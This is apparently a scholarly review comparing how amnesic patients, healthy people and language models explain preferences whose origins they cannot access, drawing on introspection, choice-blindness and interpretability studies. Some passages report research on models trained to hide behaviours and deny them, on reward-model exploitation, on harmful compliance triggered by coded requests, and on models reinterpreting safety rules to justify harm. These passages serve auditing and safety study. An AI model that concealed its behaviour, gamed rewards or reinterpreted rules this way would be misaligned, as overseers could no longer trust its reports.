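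In a second round, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also reported more accurately on new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into them, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Accuracy for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Unlike the models in the cheese experiment, these models can't have memorized the answers, because the researchers had never shown them the weights for these characters.

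Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have given the models both a way of choosing and a separate, stored description of it. A cook who learns by copying a salty cuisine might acquire both the habit of adding salt and the belief that he likes salty food, without inferring the belief from the habit. His belief would still be better grounded than a guess, because it came from the same experience as the habit. The models were also playing characters, such as Macbeth, so strictly they were explaining the characters' preferences. The researchers have since found similar results with models that chose for themselves.

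Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit this work with strong controls against guessing from the question, but they set a higher standard for introspection. A model must have information about itself that the input doesn't provide, and it must represent its own internal state as such. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would meet the first condition and might always be right, but it would not be monitoring itself in their sense. Several well-known experiments don't show that a model meets the first condition. In one, a model seemed to predict labels that researchers had derived from its internal activity, but a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well or better.

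Their second condition is too strict for deciding whether a reason is confabulated. A person has adequate grounds for saying he is hungry even if his brain has no separate system for monitoring hunger.

### Outsiders who have studied the model

Even if a model's preferences are random, an outsider might learn to explain the model by studying it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each one to predict how changes to a question would affect its own answers and the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did itself.

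*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanations of its answers with explanations by models from a different family that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting how it would behave, even when the other model was stronger.

In the first study, the outside model had trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour, while in the second its only information was that the two models had agreed on one answer. The results could both be right if models explain themselves better than an outside model with little information about them, but no better than one trained on many examples of their behaviour.

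*The Quine Test* (2026) also suggests that the accuracy of a description depends on the information used, not on who uses it. It scored descriptions of a model by how faithfully they reproduced the model's choices. When the model and an outsider each wrote a description from a record of those choices, with the same instructions, they scored almost the same (0.852 and 0.846). The model scored higher (0.904) when it described itself without such a record, but the instructions were also different, so the higher score may not reflect special self-knowledge.

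*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a comparison of twelve models from six companies, concludes that the models' self-descriptions are generic, so much of what a model says about itself may not distinguish it from other models. A shopper who says she likes soft nightgowns gives a similar answer, since most people like them.

A model that passes an observer test may still not know its reasons. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models could predict features of their own answers better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer silently and then reporting a feature of it. Similarly, a man asked whether he would choose the red or the blue coat can imagine choosing and correctly answer "the red one" without knowing why he would choose it.

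### Knowing what, on what basis and from what origin

A speaker may know what she prefers but not what the preference is based on, or know both but not where the preference came from. These distinctions are easy to miss in models because researchers often describe any accurate report of a trained tendency as self-awareness.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that never described the chooser as a risk-taker. When the researchers asked one of these models about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The answer matched the model's preference, but it didn't indicate whether the model chose gambles for the size of the prize or for some other feature, or that training had produced the preference.

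Plunkett and colleagues see two possible explanations. The model may have some access to its tendency, or training it to take risks may also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. The second would resemble the toy example about pandas and the word "gentle". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes the second explanation more plausible by showing that a small change can produce this kind of self-description. The simplest version of a common fine-tuning method was enough, and adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the full effect on behaviour. One such change could make a model both take more risks and describe itself as bolder.

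Models don't always report such tendencies when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make them do so more reliably. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can add to a model. The researchers first made hundreds of copies of a model and trained a particular behaviour into each, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour, and added the adapter to models with behaviours it had never encountered.

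One test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden, worrying behaviours that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool.

Another model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models. Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions about itself. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 biased behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models. It might, for instance, have reported that it adds unnecessary advice but not what the advice was for. If its training had worked as intended, it behaved in all these ways to get high scores. A complete explanation would also have had to mention the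 invented documents and example answers from which the behaviours originated.

The adapter left a similar gap when the researchers tried it on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in code. In seven cases it helped to reveal that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned that the requests had to be written in code.

The adapter can also cause a model to confabulate. Shenoy and colleagues report that models often claimed behaviours they did not have, usually ones the adapter had learned from other models. An investigator therefore has to check each confession against the model's behaviour. Yet much smaller versions of the adapter also worked fairly well, which suggests that the models already contained information about their real behaviours and needed only a little help to report it.

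### Using the explanation to predict new choices

If someone says that she chooses flats mainly for quiet, and her account is accurate, a stranger should be able to use it to predict her next choice. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. In one conversation a model explains how it behaves, then it acts in another, and the training rewards it if the explanation predicts the behaviour.

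The researchers first tested the method on 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own bias. The model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for each coin. Suppose that for one coin it produces seven heads and three tails. If it reports a 70 percent chance of heads, the probability of that exact sequence under that estimate is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. If it reports 50 percent, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. The first answer therefore receives a higher reward, and the researchers don't need to supply the true bias.

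Before this training, the model could imitate many coins whose bias it couldn't state. Pres and colleagues measured the accuracy of its reports with R², which is 1 for perfect reports and below 0 for reports less accurate than always giving the average. For ten coins left out of the training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. They then trained a model to state rules about which requests it would refuse. Another model given these rules predicted the refusals correctly 92 percent of the time, up from 36 percent.

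An explanation can predict choices well and still be wrong. In the cheese experiment, the statement "I like mild cheese" would have predicted the models' choices well, because most of the cheeses they had learned to reject are strong. To expose the mistake, a researcher would have to offer them a mild cheese that was not on the list.

The method can also be reversed by training the model to behave as it says it does. When Pres and colleagues did this, one measure of harmful behaviour fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard both directions as ways to make a model consistent with itself. That makes sense for a developer, but the model's explanations may then match its behaviour only because the behaviour has changed, which doesn't show that they were accurate before.

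Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model's trained explanations stay accurate when its behaviour changes. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. This is the test of changing the stated reason, except that the model has to predict the result. The predictions it was trained to give were based on an earlier version of the model. Its behaviour had since drifted slightly, so on some questions those predictions were no longer correct for the current version.

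In those cases, the model described its current behaviour 79 percent of the time, although its training had rewarded descriptions of its earlier behaviour. The figure was 82 percent for moral judgements about stories from Reddit and 63 percent for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It is good evidence that the model was not just repeating descriptions learned in training. But the effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to that of the earlier version. Otherwise, the model's explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

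The model also had an easier task than a person explaining a preference, who has to find the cause herself. The researchers pointed to the hint and asked whether it mattered. A model that can report whether a given hint affected its answer may still be unable to identify an influence that nobody has mentioned.

### Evidence from inside the network

A report can be accurate without being caused by what it describes, like the amnesic patient's lucky answer about the kind nurse. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it comes from the process that produces the behaviour. Behaviour alone can show that a report is faithful, but often not whether it is grounded.

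They repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3-32B and saved copies of the model during training. In an early copy, the model's choices already followed the random weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to make reports. For much of its training, then, the model was a little like David, in that it had stable preferences and chose by them but could not report them accurately.

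A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in the later copy the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words could then use it. They tested this on a smaller model that had learned to choose but couldn't report its weights accurately. When they confined its training to roughly the first quarter to half of its layers, its reports became much better.

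They then measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting, in 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one described itself accurately. The overlap between the parts used for each task averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers could tell the two groups apart from the overlap alone. But some accurate models had little overlap, so the method can't settle an individual case. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", one that gives true reports for the wrong reasons.

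Guo and colleagues looked for a connection between a model's answers and its explanations by copying pieces of internal activity from one question to another. Copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. In the model whose behaviour had changed without a matching change in its explanations, the correlation was 0.53. No measurement this precise is available for people. The split-brain experiments come closest, because the researchers knew what each half of the brain had seen.

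A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains two copies of a model. The first describes a piece of the original model's activity in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The description receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity.

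The descriptions are themselves sometimes confabulated. When a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might include the false claim that the text names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the general themes more reliable than the details, and trusted a claim more if it appeared in several neighbouring descriptions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activity. "The man who always sits by the window" may help a waiter find a customer, but it doesn't explain why the customer comes. Similarly, a description of a model's activity might be "the model likes Monterey Jack because it melts well." People mention the cheese and melting together so often that this description could help reconstruct the activity even if melting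 had no effect on the choice.

Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by intervening on the process it describes. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that a representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced it with a representation of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas representation to reach its answer, the replacement should not have had that effect.

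Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests of this kind. In one, a model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and shifted the model's activity in the direction of the difference between the two reconstructions. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, they edited a description so that even numbers would lose points instead of winning them, and the model's answers changed accordingly. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new instruction. They accept that the activity influenced the model's choice, but not that the description shows whether that activity was a belief, a reading of the task or a leaning towards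 certain answers.

For a stated preference, the dispute matters less if researchers use the description as a lead and then test it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which would be its actual reason for replying in Russian. This prompted the researchers to search its training data, where they traced the behavior to prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

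## What giving an invented reason does to the preference and to self-knowledge

A reason that is false when a person first gives it can become true later. The man who walked by the canal gave the trees as his reason because they sounded plausible, and only began to enjoy them afterwards. To show that this happens, a researcher would have to establish that giving a reason changes what people prefer, and that they now have the preference for that reason. There is good evidence that preferences change after people defend them, but hardly anyone has checked whether the reasons people gave become their actual reasons.

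### Preferring the face one was handed

In the original choice-blindness experiments, people explained why they had chosen a face that they had actually rejected. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose again afterwards. Forty participants chose between the faces in 15 pairs and explained six of their choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants then chose from all the pairs again, without swaps or explanations, and finally rated each face on its own.

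Participants repeated their first choice 93 percent of the time when the experimenter had not interfered, 57 percent after a swap, and 44 percent after a swap they had not noticed. So in most of the unnoticed cases, they chose the face they had first rejected. In their final ratings on a ten-point scale, participants gave rejected faces an average of 4.6, but 5.2 if the experimenter had handed them over as the chosen ones.

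People sometimes come to like a thing just by seeing more of it, and participants who explain a swapped choice spend longer looking at the face they rejected. To test whether this extra looking explains the change in preference, Johansson and colleagues openly gave 20 other people the face they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. These people repeated their first choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in a group who had received the rejected face through a swap. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that extra looking does not explain all of the change.

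When a participant gives reasons for choosing a swapped face, she may be wrong about her own preference and still prefer the face she first picked. Or her preference may have changed when she accepted the photograph, and she correctly reports the new one without realising that it is new. The second round of choices supports the idea that preferences changed for many participants, though not for those who went back to their first pick. In either case, "I chose her for her dark hair" is false, because the speaker never made that choice. But if her preference has changed, "I like her dark hair" may be true.

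Participants had to explain every swapped choice they accepted. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether explaining a choice had any effect beyond that of believing one had made it.

### Arguing for an opinion one did not hold

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, separated the effect of giving reasons from the effect of being shown a false answer. They asked 140 people at a Swedish university to mark on a line from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that all elementary school pupils should get free help with homework. The tablet used for the survey moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the line. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person. Half of the people only had to read out where the mark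 was and say what it meant. The others also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone could change an answer that looked wrong, and people corrected about half of the altered ones.

A few minutes later everyone filled in a paper survey that repeated the statements, and they did so again after about a week. The researchers then ran the whole experiment again with 232 people. Their combined estimates give the following shifts towards the false answer, in points on the scale, when people had accepted an altered answer:

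| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only read out the altered answer | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Also argued for it | 30.3 | 20.2 |

In the first experiment, people moved to the other side of the line in the first paper survey on 73 percent of the altered answers they had accepted. After a week the figure was 41 percent, compared with 12 percent for answers the tablet had not altered.

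Believing that one holds a view is therefore enough to shift it, and arguing for the view seems to add about ten points. That extra shift is less certain than it looks in the table. People who had to give reasons corrected slightly more of the altered answers, so the answers they accepted may have been about issues on which they were easier to move. People's confidence in their first answer did not predict how far they later moved, which counts against this explanation. But when Strandberg and colleagues compared the two groups on all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, those who had given reasons had not moved significantly further. Asking for reasons may give people another chance to notice the alteration, while moving those who miss it further toward the altered answer.

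If arguing for an answer changes people's views, arguing for longer does not seem to change them more. In the second experiment, people who accepted an altered answer spoke for very different lengths of time, but those who spoke longer did not change their views significantly more.

Political opinions make it easy to see how an invented reason could become a real one. Suppose a woman marked on a tablet that she opposed free homework help, the tablet reversed her answer, and she then explained that such help gives poorer children a fair chance. That is a real consideration in the policy's favour, although it can't have produced her original answer. If she still supports the policy a week later because it is fair, her invented reason has become the real basis of her opinion. A researcher could test this by showing her evidence that mainly well-off families use the help and seeing whether her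 support falls. Strandberg and colleagues measured only how far people's opinions had moved, so a participant like her may have forgotten her argument and remembered only which side she was supposedly on.

### When the reasons do not fit the feeling

The people in these experiments looked for reasons to support the answer in front of them, but the reasons that come to mind can also conflict with what a person feels. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues studied this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), in which 43 women at the University of Virginia each rated five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Before rating them, about half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans.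 The experimenter then offered each woman a poster to keep and left the room while she picked one.

Of the 21 women who had written about their studies, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had written down reasons. About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall and how much they liked it. The women who had written down reasons were less satisfied.

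Wilson and colleagues suggest that the good points of a funny poster are easier to put into words than those of a Monet. The women listed about twice as many good points as bad ones for the humorous posters, but almost as many bad points as good ones for the paintings. Their ratings then closely matched the attitude their reasons implied, with an average correlation of 0.93.

Psychologists describe choices with a weighted sum, which may explain what happened. Suppose a woman normally gives a weight of 80 to a picture's mood and 20 to its humour. The Monet scores 0.9 for mood and 0 for humour, so it is worth 72 to her. The cat scores 0.2 for mood and 0.9 for humour, so it is worth 16 + 18 = 34. While she is writing down reasons, humour is easier to describe, and her weights change to 30 for mood and 70 for humour. The Monet is now worth 27 and the cat 69, so she takes the cat. Three weeks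 later she is no longer analysing her reasons and her weights have returned to 80 and 20, so the cat on her wall is worth 34 to her again.

If this account is right, "I like it because it's funny" was true when she chose the poster, because writing down the reason had temporarily made humour the basis of her preference. However, the evidence that her preference later changed back is weak. The researchers did not ask the women what they thought of the posters before the writing task, and they reached only six of the women who had written down reasons and taken a humorous poster. Women who had written down reasons and taken a painting were also somewhat less satisfied than the other women who took paintings, although the account gives them no obvious cause for regret.

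The effect was clearest in women who had taken few art courses. Women who had taken more courses gave reasons for and against the paintings that were more consistent with each other, and their ratings changed less.

Wilson and colleagues also point out that a false reason does no harm to a preference it agrees with. Someone who likes a painting and credits its colours will go on liking it even if the colours had nothing to do with it. Many reasons that an amnesic patient might invent would be similarly harmless. A man who says he likes a nurse for her kind eyes has no new reason to like her less. But if he likes her because of a kindness last week that he has forgotten, and she has a sharp voice and a stern face, he might notice only her faults when asked to explain his liking and, for a time, like her less. Researchers have not tested this in patients.

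### Whether a forgotten choice still changes a preference

A patient with dense amnesia soon forgets both what caused her preference and the reason she gave for it. Giving the reason can have a lasting effect only if that effect doesn't depend on remembering the reason. Psychologists have studied a similar question, whether choosing something makes a person like it more even after she has forgotten the choice.

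In 1956 Jack Brehm found that after people chose between two household appliances they liked about equally, they rated the one they had chosen higher and the other lower. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people adjust their attitudes because it is unpleasant to have acted against them. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change without discomfort, by proposing that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, as an onlooker would. Johansson and colleagues lean towards Bem because people who miss a swap do not show the widened pupils, a sign of surprise, that people show when they notice one.

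Both theories seem to require that people remember what they chose. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 amnesic patients, half of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, and 12 healthy people of similar age. Each person ranked 15 art prints and later said which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair was the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other was their 6th and 12th. After a distracting task, they ranked all the prints again.

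The patients ranked the prints they had chosen higher than before and the ones they had rejected lower, which changed the gap between them by an average of 2.33 places, compared with 1.98 for the healthy people. Yet the patients did not remember their choices. When they recognized a print from the critical choice, they correctly said whether they had chosen or rejected it only 44 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The healthy people were right 91 percent of the time.

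Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can revise a preference to fit a choice without remembering the choice. They acknowledged that the revision might happen as people choose, while even the patients still have the choice in mind. Nobody asked the patients to explain anything, so if the conclusion is right, people can also revise a preference this way without inventing a reason.

Chen and Risen later found a flaw in the method. Suppose a patient's true liking is 7 out of 10 for print A and 5 for print B, but her first ratings are slightly off and she gives both a 6. She chooses A because she likes it more. Her second ratings happen to be accurate, so the gap between her ratings grows by 2 although her liking never changed. Researchers can guard against this by having people rate everything twice before they choose. If the gap grows just as much, the choice can't have caused it.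 Lieberman and colleagues had checked that prints the patients didn't choose between kept their places in the ranking, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the error arises when a choice reveals which of two things a person already liked better.

Choosing does change preferences in healthy people, though less than psychologists once thought. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average change of 0.40 standard deviations. The effect may not extend to every kind of choice, since *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large online experiment, found no such effect on decisions about risk.

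Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, looked for the effect in 12 patients with impaired memory and used the extra control, in which people choose only after both ratings. The patients rated holiday destinations and chose between pairs of them. The gap between their ratings of chosen and rejected destinations grew a great deal, as in the earlier study. But for choices the patients had forgotten, the gap grew no more when they chose before the second rating than when they chose after it. Choosing widened the gap only when they remembered the choice, and the same was true of healthy people. In a separate group of healthy volunteers, activity in the left hippocampus during the second rating showed a matching pattern.

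This seriously weakens Lieberman and colleagues' case but doesn't refute it. The patients in the later study had mild impairment and moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus, not dense amnesia. They identified only 27 percent of their choices correctly, when guessing would have produced 25 percent, so many of the choices counted as remembered were probably lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues tried to exclude these by counting only choices the patients also felt they remembered, and the result was the same. The memory test also came last, so the change in liking could have produced the apparent memory. A patient who had come to like Greece more might have inferred from her liking that she had chosen it. The best test would be to repeat the 2001 experiment on densely amnesic patients with the control it lacked.

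*Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* also found that people who misremembered their first choice were much more likely to reverse it later. Chammat and colleagues propose that participants in the choice-blindness experiment came to prefer the swapped face because they remembered choosing it. If memories of past choices, true or false, help keep preferences stable, then an amnesic patient's explanations should have little lasting effect on what she likes. She might say on Monday that she likes a nurse for her voice and on Friday that it is for her smile, while her liking stays the same.

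### Reasons that come from training

Conversations don't normally change a language model's weights, so a reason the model invents in one conversation has no effect on the next. A reason in the training data can have lasting effects on a model, but the model usually didn't invent it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how much a reason of this kind can matter. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of invented documents about how the model was supposed to behave. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a commitment to America, and the second's by a commitment to things that ordinary people can afford. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the model expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy took more pro-American positions on economic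 and cultural questions, and the second preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. Models trained only on the documents showed these wider preferences less strongly.

In the three-constitution experiment, both the example answers and the documents differed. Here the cheese conversations were identical, so the documents must have made the difference. Similarly, two children could learn to switch off the lights, one from parents who say that electricity is expensive and the other from parents who say that power stations pollute. They would behave alike until they moved somewhere with free electricity, where only the second child would still have the reason they were taught.

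These results show that a reason can influence how a preference extends to new cases, but not that the original preference has come to depend on that reason. A researcher could test whether it has by telling the second model that Brie now costs less than cream cheese and seeing whether its choice changed.

Li and colleagues found that explanations also mattered for safety rules. Qwen2.5-32B, trained on rules without explanations, sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. The rate of such misuse was 20 percent with the rules alone, 12 percent with more detailed rules added, and 2 percent with the reasons behind the rules added.

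A model can also learn more from training than is explicit in the text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, unlovable or worthless, or the opposite, but almost never named it. The models then answered a questionnaire about other things, including how they would cope with a difficulty or explain an event. Training on a given belief raised the share of answers that matched it from 17 percent to between 31 and 41 percent, depending on the model.

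The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained to react as if they were incapable said they didn't know roughly three to six times as often as models taught the opposite belief. The same sentences had a smaller effect when the researchers presented them as the thoughts of someone called Sam. In one model, the share of matching answers rose by 16.5 percentage points instead of 22.

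"Belief" here means a consistent pattern of answers, and the reactions were not reasons for preferences. But the results suggest that training a model to give a particular kind of reason could change more than its explanations. A model that learned to say it preferred easy tasks because it wasn't clever enough for hard ones might also start giving up on questions it could answer.

Neither experiment shows what happens when a model invents a reason. Li and colleagues wrote the reasons into the documents before the cheese training, so the reasons could help form the preferences. The man on the canal path invented his reason years after he began to prefer the route. A closer parallel would be a model that made up a reason for a preference it already had, and whose developer then used the conversation as training data. The invented reason might then affect other preferences, as the reasons in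 the documents did.

### The dispute over costs and benefits

Some philosophers think that an invented reason can do the speaker good. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, argue that a patient's false memories can have epistemic benefits, which are benefits for what she knows or is able to find out, and that she could not get these benefits in any other way. A similar argument for invented reasons has three premises and a conclusion:

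1. The patient has no means of discovering what caused her preference.
2. If she gives a reason, other people respond to it, and she may learn something from what they tell her.
3. If she says that she doesn't know, they will drop the subject.
4. So her false reason gives her a chance to learn something that she would otherwise have missed.

The woman with dementia who accused her carer of stealing her purse may be an example. The purse was in the drawer, but her false accusation might lead her daughter to ask how the carer treats her mother. The accusation mainly harms the carer, who could lose her job.

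The third premise is doubtful. If the mother had said, "I don't know, but I hate being alone with her," her daughter would have had at least as much cause to ask questions, and nobody would have accused the carer of theft. The argument is more convincing when a patient doesn't recognise that she is guessing and so can't say she doesn't know. A false reason may then be the best she can manage, but this doesn't justify inventing one when a person can do better.

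Bortolotti and a co-author argue in *Epistemic Innocence and Memory Distortion* that the processes that produce some distorted memories also help people gain true beliefs and knowledge. Something similar may be true of the habit of looking for plausible causes, which often leads people to the right explanation, as when a man who feels ill blames the fish he ate. But a process can be useful in general even if some of the mistakes it produces are not.

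*Confabulatory explanations* argues that a person deserves less blame for a false explanation if the true one was unavailable to her. For a healthy shopper, the limits of introspection put the truth out of reach, and for a patient it may be brain damage. That is a reason to be gentle with both, but it doesn't mean that either has gained anything by giving the false explanation.

Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin question the assumption that people who explain themselves are only reporting what is in their minds. In their view, people also shape themselves by giving explanations. If a woman tells her friends that she supports a policy because it is fair, they will expect her to care about fairness, and she may try to live up to that. Her explanation works partly like a promise, which people judge by what she does next. The political experiments fit this idea well, since many people still held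 a view a week after defending it. The poster experiment fits it less well, because the women seem to have stopped following their written reasons within weeks. Later behavior also can't make a false claim about the past true. Even if the woman became devoted to fairness, her first answer would still have come from something else.

Richard Moran emphasizes responsibility. He argues that a person normally knows what she believes by making up her mind, not by observing herself. When someone asks whether she thinks a policy is fair, she considers the policy, not her own psychology. So if someone asks why she supports it, she should give the considerations she is prepared to stand by. In *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, Sophie Keeling also holds that people owe more than an account of causes.

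Moran's account suits opinions better than tastes. A woman who distrusts her dentist can ask herself whether he deserves it, and if she decides that he doesn't, she can stop warning her friends about him, though she may still tense up in his chair. She has even less to decide about a liking for mild cheese. A person also doesn't learn how she came to hold a view by taking responsibility for it. Some of the people whose answers the tablet had reversed defended the new views as their own. Moran could reply that the views had become theirs, since they were willing to stand by the reasons. That may be right, but these people were still wrong about what they had first answered.

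Peter Carruthers is more sceptical. He thinks that people know their own attitudes in much the same way as they know other people's, by interpreting the evidence, which includes their behaviour and circumstances. Robin Scaife also takes confabulation to be a threat to self-knowledge. A sceptical argument of this kind can be set out as follows:

1. People often give false accounts of their own minds.
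2. A false account seems to the speaker just like a true one.
3. If a person can't tell her false accounts from her true ones, she doesn't have knowledge even when her account is true.
4. So people know much less about their own minds than they think.

Adam Andreotta argues that the evidence on confabulation does not show that people cannot know their attitudes by introspection. The first premise of the sceptical argument, he says, confuses attitudes with their causes. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but they knew which pair they preferred. Choice blindness seems to be stronger evidence for the sceptic, because participants appear to be wrong about the preference itself. But if their preferences had already changed by the time they explained them, they were right about what they preferred at that moment.

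The third premise is too strong. A woman who sometimes mistakes a stranger for an acquaintance can still recognize her own sister. Whether she knows it is her sister depends on how often she makes mistakes in cases of that kind. Morris and colleagues found that people were mostly accurate when they reported how much weight they had given to the features of a home, so a person who says that she chose a flat for its quietness may well know that she did. She has less claim to know that the order in which she saw the flats made no difference.

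### A truthful answer when the origin is lost

Suppose the woman who distrusts her dentist realises she has forgotten how her distrust began, and a friend asks the reason for it. She could say, "I can't remember how it started. I get nervous when he talks fast and I'm fine when he slows down. He also missed two cavities, but I didn't trust him before that." She has grounds for every part of this answer. She admits she has forgotten the origin, describes what affects her now, and offers the cavities as a justification without claiming they caused her distrust.

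"I don't know" would also be a truthful answer about the origin, but it would leave out things she does know and her friend might want to hear. "For no reason" would be unjustified, because forgetting a cause is not evidence that there wasn't one.

She could add a guess, such as "I suppose he hurt me once". But as she repeats it, she may drop "I suppose" and come to mistake the guess for a memory, which would be a failure of source monitoring.

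If the preference affects an important decision, she also needs to decide how far to rely on it. Her distrust may have come from good evidence or from a misunderstanding. She can't tell which by examining the feeling, but she can ask another dentist to look at her teeth.

A patient with dense amnesia may not know that she has forgotten anything, and if someone tells her, she will soon forget that too. Her family can make it easier for her to answer truthfully by asking about the present. They might ask "What is it like when the carer is here?", which she may be able to answer, rather than "Why don't you like her?", which could lead her to supply a past event.

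A language model could give a similar answer about a preference for mild cheese. It could say that training probably produced the preference, that it can't recall the training, and that it doesn't know whether the way a cheese melts affects its choices. But a developer could train a model to say this about every preference. If a user had just told the model to recommend only mild cheeses, the answer would be false, because the cause would be the user's instruction in the conversation.

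## How far patients, healthy people and language models are alike

An amnesic patient might say that she likes a nurse for her smile. A shopper says that he chose his stockings for their softness, and a language model says that it likes Monterey Jack because it melts well. The answers sound so similar that it is tempting to explain them all in the same way. The argument from analogy runs:

1. The patient, the healthy person and the model each have a preference.
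2. None of them has access to its origin.
3. Each gives a fluent reason when asked for one.
4. So the same kind of process produces the reason in all three.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of some patients and some models. David preferred the kind stranger, but most amnesic patients who played the gambling task never came to prefer the better decks. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained chose the listed cheeses almost every time, whatever the wording. Terry's models gave their odd political ratings only occasionally, so they may have had no preference to explain.

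The cheese models have preferences if "preference" means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, though some readers will object that a program can't prefer anything. Chacón Sartori deals with a similar objection by applying words such as "grounded" to models literally but defining them by measurable features of the output, with no claim about inner experience. But "preference" then implies less about the models than it does about David, who flinched when he saw the woman he disliked.

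Premise 2 is true of David but only partly true of healthy voters, who may remember a few of the facts that shaped their view of a candidate. It isn't true of every model, because one of the cheese models had learned from its training documents that a constitution assigned its preferences.

A speaker can also know what drives a preference without knowing where it came from. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their models described their choices better than chance before being trained on particular preferences, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Models can't use common sense to work out preferences that researchers have drawn at random, and only the largest model, with 32 billion weights, showed signs of learning to report those without being trained to describe itself.

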